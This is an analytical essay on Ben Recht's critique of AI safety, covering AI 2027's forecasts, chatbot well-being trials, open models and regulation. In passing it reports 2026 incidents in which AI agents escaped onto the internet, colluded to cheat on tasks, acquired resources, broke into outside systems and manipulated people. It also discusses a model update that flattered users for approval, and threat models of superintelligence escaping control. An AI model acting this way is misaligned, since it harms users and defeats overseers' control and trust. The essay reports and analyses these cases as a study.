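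Most of Alexander's evidence comes from Pinker's past statements. In 2022 the two men took part in a debate about language models that could not work out how many trophies are on a table after someone adds one to two. Pinker doubted that larger models would overcome such failures, but GPT-4 did. In 2023 Pinker pointed to other simple errors and doubted that the technology would improve exponentially. Alexander notes that an OpenAI model has since solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the mathematics of fluids. He also argues that abilities tend to occur together. The models that translate best are also the best at writing sonnets and forecasting politics, and researchers have found similar patterns in rats, primates and birds.

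This is a good answer to anyone who concludes that AI will never do something because it cannot do it yet, but a weaker one to Recht, who does not predict in either post that progress will stop. He objects to what the builders want and how much power they have, and faster progress would make that objection more urgent. Steady improvement also does not answer Cegłowski's cat example, which is meant to show that intelligence does not automatically bring control over others. Pinker returned to the dispute in November with *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026), an essay that separates AI safety from AI doom.

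### How *AI 2027* has fared

Recht calls the dated predictions in *AI 2027* "a decidedly mixed bag". He says that many had already happened when the document appeared and that many others have not come true, including the stock market boom predicted for 2026. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote the scenario, found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. They raised this to about 75% in July after more data came in. A year of progress in the story takes about 18 months in reality at 65% of the predicted pace, and 16 months at 75%.

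| Prediction | *AI 2027* | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's yearly revenue rate, late 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's advantage over its rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months over US rivals |

Lifland and Kokotajlo had a reason to be generous in grading their own work, but they chose the lower of two averages. Averaging all 15 numerical predictions individually gives 75% in the February figures. Seven of the 15 concerned computing power, so they averaged by category instead, which lowered the result to between 58% and 66%.

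Their grading also supports some of Recht's complaints. They admit that their description of how companies write rules for a model's behaviour was already true when they published it. One of their most important measures is the length of coding task, in human working time, that an AI can complete four times out of five. Progress on it was slightly ahead of schedule compared with their model but a third behind compared with the graph they originally published, which contained an error, so it is fair to call the prediction imprecise.

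The results fit Recht's theory in another way. Revenue and computing power, which depend heavily on investment, grew roughly on schedule. The authors had expected the bug-fixing score to rise 13 points from its starting level of 72%, but it rose only 2.5. They also overestimated how much AI speeds up AI research. We would expect this pattern if investment produces growth more reliably than it produces discoveries. But fifteen predictions are too few to settle the matter, and research speed fell short mainly because the authors had overestimated the starting point.

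The philosopher Dan Williams (2026) points out in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* that each claim about imminent superintelligence combines a direction with a speed and a scale. *AI 2027* has done well on direction and less well on speed, and its forecasts of speed have changed more than once. FutureSearch, a forecasting company that worked on the project's timelines and expected slower progress, says the forecasts moved towards its view during 2025 and moved back early in 2026. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) explain in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that AI agents had improved at coding faster than they expected. Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that a company would rather keep than its human programmers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, shortened the estimates slightly again in August.

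All the graded predictions come from the early part of the story. The most important claim, that a superintelligence would escape its makers' control and might kill everyone, comes later. A forecaster could be right about every product launch and valuation but wrong about that claim, or the reverse.

### A plan can also be a good forecast

Recht is right that *AI 2027* drew on the industry's plans. It was informed by about 25 role-playing exercises and comments from more than 100 people, many of them AI specialists. But a prediction can be somebody's plan and still be true. If a city has approved a bridge, hired the builders and set aside the money, a forecast that the bridge will open is better for taking the plan into account. Recht's own account of engineering implies the same about AI, since he argues that engineers with enough resources can bend the world to their will.

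Recent evidence supports Recht on this. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it too. AI company leaders were only slightly too optimistic, and what they promised within six months usually took six to 18 months. People with plans and money therefore predicted the near future of AI fairly well, though they may also have known more because they could see unreleased models.

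Investment makes a plan more likely to succeed only if somebody can work out how to carry it out. Starting in 1982, Japan's government spent ten years and hundreds of millions of dollars on "fifth generation" computers that were supposed to reason much as people do, but the project fell far short of its aims. Nobody knows yet whether present methods are enough to build superintelligence.

Calling a scenario a design document has the practical advantage of implying that people can cancel the project, rather than only prepare for it as they would for an earthquake. Recht tells Anthropic's staff that they could use their new wealth to work on something they do not consider inevitable. Many people who fear extinction also deny that superintelligence is inevitable, which is why they call on governments to stop companies from building it.

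### Where Recht parts from those who fear extinction

Recht and the people he calls a death cult both start from what the leading AI companies say they want to build. *The Problem* (Bensinger et al., 2025), an introduction to AI existential risk from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, opens with that goal. Bensinger and colleagues take the goal as seriously as Recht does. They argue that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would very probably have the wrong goals, and that the expected result is human extinction. In their view, the disaster would happen because the companies failed to get what they wanted.

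Recht writes as if the disaster were part of what the companies wanted. He says they hope to see a machine god rule the Earth, "either by killing us all or making us pets", and that these desires "should scare us". He says technologists have been expressing these hopes for decades, but in the post he does not quote any company that wants humanity to die out. Anthropic lists existential risk among the dangers to its investors, which suggests that extinction is not one of its goals. It is much easier to show that the companies want to build superintelligence and are willing to take the risk.

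Kokotajlo and his co-authors on *AI 2027* do not want their darker ending either. In an interview with Rodriguez, Kokotajlo discusses the danger that a few superintelligent systems could end up controlling everything while nobody knows how to determine their values. His scenario combines the industry's plan with a prediction about how it will go wrong, much as a safety inspector might use an architect's drawings to predict a building's collapse.

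In Recht's view, better motives would therefore solve much more of the problem than they would in Yudkowsky's. Recht ends *The Reverent in the Right* by asking his friends to "imagine a new story" and write design documents for a world that everyone wants to live in. That is sensible advice if the danger comes from what the builders want. But Yudkowsky and Soares put "anyone" in the title of their book because they think well-meaning builders would lose control too.

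The incidents of 2026 bear on this disagreement. Yudkowsky and colleagues describe how AI agents at OpenAI got onto the internet, worked together to cheat on their tasks and acquire resources, and broke into other companies' systems. In a similar incident at Anthropic, an agent manipulated people. There is no sign that the companies planned any of this, so it is hard to explain the incidents as companies carrying out a design. They show that a company can build roughly the agent it wanted and still fail to control it. Recht could fairly answer that people decided how to train these agents and how closely to watch them, and that companies in less of a hurry might have decided differently. The incidents also fall far short of *AI 2027*'s ending, because none of them led to a lasting loss of control.

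They cast doubt on Recht's claim that engineering is all about control. The speech he wrote with Rahimi, which compares machine learning to alchemy, does too. Engineers who don't understand why their system works have less control over it than bridge builders have over a bridge, however much money they have.

Recht does not say in either post whether he thinks anyone could build a superintelligence. If nobody can, the harm comes from the wealth, data centres and political influence that companies gather while trying. If it is possible, his argument about money and engineering is a reason to expect it sooner, and he would still have to explain why its makers could control it.

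## What does Recht think AI safety should mean?

Recht thinks AI safety should begin with the people who already use AI products. He made this case in an August 2025 post, *The Banal Evil of AI Safety*, after news stories about a young man's suicide, an investor's public breakdown, and people who grieved when a company changed the model they treated as a companion. The title echoes "the banality of evil", a phrase the philosopher Hannah Arendt applied to a Nazi official who did terrible things without thinking about them. Recht accuses AI safety developers of a "general blindness" to what harm might mean, and calls it "unforgivable".

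He contrasts these cases with the field's thought experiments. In the best known, which Bostrom published in 2003, someone tells a very capable AI to make paperclips, and it turns everything it can reach into paperclips, including people. The AI is dangerous because its goal leaves out something people care about. Recht also mentions a robot that kills your pet when you send it for coffee. He seems to have merged two of Stuart Russell's examples, a robot that cooks the family cat for hungry children and one that disables its off switch so that no one can stop it from fetching coffee.

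Recht says the field should have listened to warnings that go back to ELIZA, a program Joseph Weizenbaum wrote at MIT in the 1960s. ELIZA imitated a psychotherapist by turning people's words into questions. It understood nothing, but Weizenbaum's secretary, who had watched him work on it for months, asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it alone. The episode disturbed Weizenbaum, who became a prominent critic of his field.

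The paperclip story and the chatbot stories have more in common than Recht allows. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update after a few days because the model had begun flattering users absurdly. The company partly blamed a training change that rewarded the model for users' thumbs-up ratings. A system that wins approval at the expense of the person giving it has the paperclip machine's fault on a small scale. According to a critique in Psychiatric Times (2025), constant validation can comfort someone under everyday stress but makes chatbots "tragically incompetent" at helping people with severe mental illness test their beliefs against reality. Safety researchers had a theory that fits this failure, but few of them looked for its effects on users' minds.

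"General blindness" is still too strong. In the same month as Recht's post, Rath, Armstrong and Gorman (2025), in *Response and Prompt Evaluation to Prevent Parasocial Relationships with Chatbots*, tested a system in which a language model monitors a conversation for signs of one-sided attachment. Stuart Armstrong had spent years studying the dangers of superintelligence. But the test used only thirty invented dialogues and came nearly three years after ChatGPT's launch, so it is weak evidence that the field had made the problem a priority. MIT Media Lab's *Introducing the Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* cites a 2025 study that gives Recht stronger support. In that study, models that had passed conventional safety tests still left users worse off in most of the high-risk scenarios examined.

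### Do chatbots make people unhappier?

Recht expects his opponents to dismiss the news stories as anecdotes, so he offers them a randomized trial "showing that chatbots immiserate people". He does not name the trial in that passage, but his description fits a study by MIT and OpenAI researchers. If he means that study, he overstates its results.

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned them to one of nine groups, which combined text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice with personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic. They measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and compulsive use.

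| Comparison | Result | Did the researchers assign it at random? |
|---|---|---|
| End of the trial with the start | Slightly less lonely, slightly less contact with people | No |
| Longer daily use with shorter | Lonelier, less contact, more dependence and compulsive use | No |
| Voice with text | Less lonely and less dependent, but the benefit faded with longer use | Yes |
| Personal topics with free choice | Slightly lonelier, but less dependent | Yes |

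Everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so the trial cannot show whether chatbots make people unhappier than they would otherwise be. Fang and colleagues acknowledge this and add that holidays or the season might explain the changes over the four weeks. The result for longer use comes closest to Recht's claim, but participants chose how long to talk, and lonely people may talk to chatbots more. Personal topics did increase loneliness, by an estimated 0.03 on a scale from 1 to 4, but that estimate adjusts for time spent chatting, which also varied between the groups. Participants used the chatbot for about five minutes a day on average, and the heaviest user averaged under half an hour, so the trial provides little evidence about people who talk to a chatbot for hours.

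The missing comparison matters because, as Tappin points out in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?*, whether chatbots harm or help people depends on what those people would have done instead. In a trial of Therabot, a chatbot that experts had trained for mental health treatment, users improved more than people on a waiting list. A comparison with a good human therapist might have come out differently. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger trial of ordinary chatbots, with 2,302 people in Britain. After a 20-minute talk with an OpenAI model about health, careers or relationships, 75% of participants said they had followed its advice, but the advice did not improve their well-being. That is disappointing given how many people followed it, but it is not evidence that chatbots make people miserable.

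Recht would have done better to defend the anecdotes. If a chatbot set off a severe crisis in one user in 10,000, a trial with 981 people would have about a 9% chance of including at least one case, while a product with 100 million users would cause 10,000 of them. Drug regulators collect reports from doctors and patients after they approve a medicine because trials miss rare harms. A report of a crisis in a chatbot user cannot prove that the chatbot caused it, but it is a reason to investigate even when the average result is reassuring.

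Such cases also fit the traditional meaning of safety. Fearnley and Habli, in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, argue that people who talk about AI have stretched the word "safety" beyond its meaning in safety science, to cover milder harms and new kinds of harm. Counting slight loneliness as a safety problem might stretch the word in this way, but counting suicide as one does not.

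### Open models and public audits

Recht's main proposal is to build AI in the open. *The World Is Something We Make* (Recht, 2026) starts from the statistician David Donoho's idea of "frictionless reproducibility", a culture in which researchers share data, code and benchmarks so that anyone can repeat and improve on a result. Recht traces this practice to 1960s work at Bell Labs on reading handwritten digits and credits it with much of the progress since, including the prediction of protein structures. He says companies then closed off their language models because they had trained them on illegally acquired data, and later justified the secrecy by citing competition and "fantastical stories about sci-fi safety".

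Many companies already release a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, so that anyone can download and run it. Recht compares this to giving someone a program without its source code. He wants companies to release the training data, code and development process as well. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) similarly distinguishes open-weight models, such as those of Meta and DeepSeek, from open-source models, such as those of the research institute Ai2. Nvidia's Nemotron models fall in between because the company releases much, but not all, of their training data. Ai2 and a project called Marin are the only two efforts Recht knows of that are committed to full openness. He thinks they can find enough people and data, but not enough computing power, and suggests that supporters donate and share idle machines.

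One of Recht's earlier projects shows what public auditing can achieve. In 2019 he and three colleagues built a new test set for ImageNet, a famous image recognition benchmark, by following the original published procedure as closely as they could. Existing models scored 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new pictures, although the best models mostly stayed the best. The researchers could find this because they had the models and a description of how the original data was collected.

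Auditing chatbots for psychological harm is harder. Much of the evidence is in private conversations, which would stay private even if a company published all its code and training data. Outsiders can already run some tests on closed models, and the MIT Media Lab designed ImpactBench as a public benchmark for effects on users. Full openness would also let auditors trace flattery to the training that produced it. But it would let anyone build a companion app on the model without the safeguards, so Recht's remedy does not by itself protect the people he accuses the field of neglecting.

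### Who would enforce it?

Recht says little about enforcement in these posts. In *Less Popular Than Coal*, Recht (2026) reacts to the nearly fifty local ballot measures on data centres in November's elections, all of which seemed to be going against the industry. He calls for a "complete reboot" and collective action, and tells AI workers to stand up to their employers, adding that an open letter doesn't count. Then he asks his readers how to do it. He objects strongly to the companies' wealth and political influence, but he doesn't propose a regulator, a liability rule or a compulsory test, either there or in his posts on open models and the Anthropic flotation.

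Others have been more specific. In *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) trace the concentration of power to markets that Congress never properly regulated, including cloud computing, search engines and app stores, and call for a new expert agency. In *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process*, MacCarthy and Beier (2026) call for legal oversight of research and testing, because the AI agents that broke into outside systems in 2026 had not yet been released. Recht's open development would let outsiders see more of that work, but it wouldn't give them the authority to stop a reckless experiment.

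OpenAI already faces pressure from lawsuits and state officials. First Things' *The Twisted Consequences of Chatbots* describes seven lawsuits filed against the company on a single day in November 2025, three of them by people who said ChatGPT had provoked a mental health crisis. In September 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware wrote to OpenAI with concerns about ChatGPT's safety for young users. OpenAI introduced parental controls later that month.

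The lawsuits contain allegations, not findings, but they show how liability could work without the evidence Recht thought he had. Someone who sues over a crisis has to show what the product did to one person, so the case could succeed even if chatbots don't harm the average user. The threat of damages gives a company a reason to test its product before release. The weakness of liability is that courts usually act only after somebody has been hurt.

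### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue for a similar position in more detail in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). By "normal" they mean that AI resembles electricity or the internet, which changed the world over decades while people and institutions adapted. They distinguish between inventing a method, building useful products with it, and getting people to adopt those products, and argue that the later stages are slow, especially where mistakes are dangerous. They expect people to keep control through ordinary means such as audits, monitoring and limits on what a system may do.

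Like Recht, Narayanan and Kapoor distrust policies built around superintelligence and worry about concentrated power. They also support open models, because they think restricting AI to a few companies would create single points of failure. But their argument depends on a prediction that change will be slow, while Recht's complaint about power would stand even if change were fast. Recht says that Anthropic has already remade software engineering, which counts against their prediction, at least in that profession. Narayanan and Kapoor are also more patient with the other side. They treat misalignment as an engineering problem that needs several layers of defence, and they call for "resilience", which includes better incident reporting and stronger institutions. A government could start on these measures now, but Recht's call for a reboot gives it no such steps to take.

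### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Recht's charge of neglect implies that imagined catastrophes have taken attention away from real victims. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested a version of this idea in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In three survey experiments with 10,800 people, they showed participants news headlines about AI's potential catastrophes, immediate harms or benefits. The catastrophe headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which remained their greater concern.

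This is good evidence about public opinion. But Recht's complaint is about the people who build AI, and this is weaker evidence about laboratories, where time spent on one problem is taken from others. The trial of personal advice is somewhat reassuring on this point, because it came from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that also tests advanced models for dangerous abilities.

An essay in Imagining the Digital Future's *The Story of AI Might Be This* goes further and treats the two problems as one. It argues that chatbots still encourage suicide because nobody knows how to make AI reliably do what people want, even though companies face lawsuits and bad publicity when this happens and have hired many researchers to prevent it. The flattery episode fits that explanation, but the essay understates how much choice the companies had. They also profit when people keep talking,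 and they could have tested more and released later.

### Accidents without a second chance

Engineers ordinarily make things safer by learning from failure. After a plane crash, investigators find the cause and manufacturers change the design. People who fear extinction reply that this method fails if the first serious accident kills everyone, and that lawsuits would be useless too because no one would be left to sue. Bensinger and colleagues therefore want governments to act before anyone builds a superintelligence.

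Smaller accidents may come first, and people may learn enough from them to prevent the large one. The agent break-ins of 2026 support this hope, because they did limited damage and led to calls for new rules. But a fix that works on an agent people can switch off may not work on one they can't.

Recht's plan for open models has a related problem. OpenAI ran its model on its own computers, so it could withdraw the update that made the model flatter users. But nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded, and anyone with a copy can try to train the safeguards out of the model.

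Some people who fear runaway AI consider open-weight models a lesser danger. danielms (2026), in *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem*, wants to stop the most advanced AI development but sees no need to ban open weights, because today's open models are too weak to improve themselves and smaller laboratories lack the necessary computing power. danielms discloses working for a company that serves such models. Recht both hopes and predicts that, given a fully open model as good as Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, the community would learn within months to train it 1,000 times more efficiently. If he is right, a shortage of computing power would protect people much less than danielms expects.
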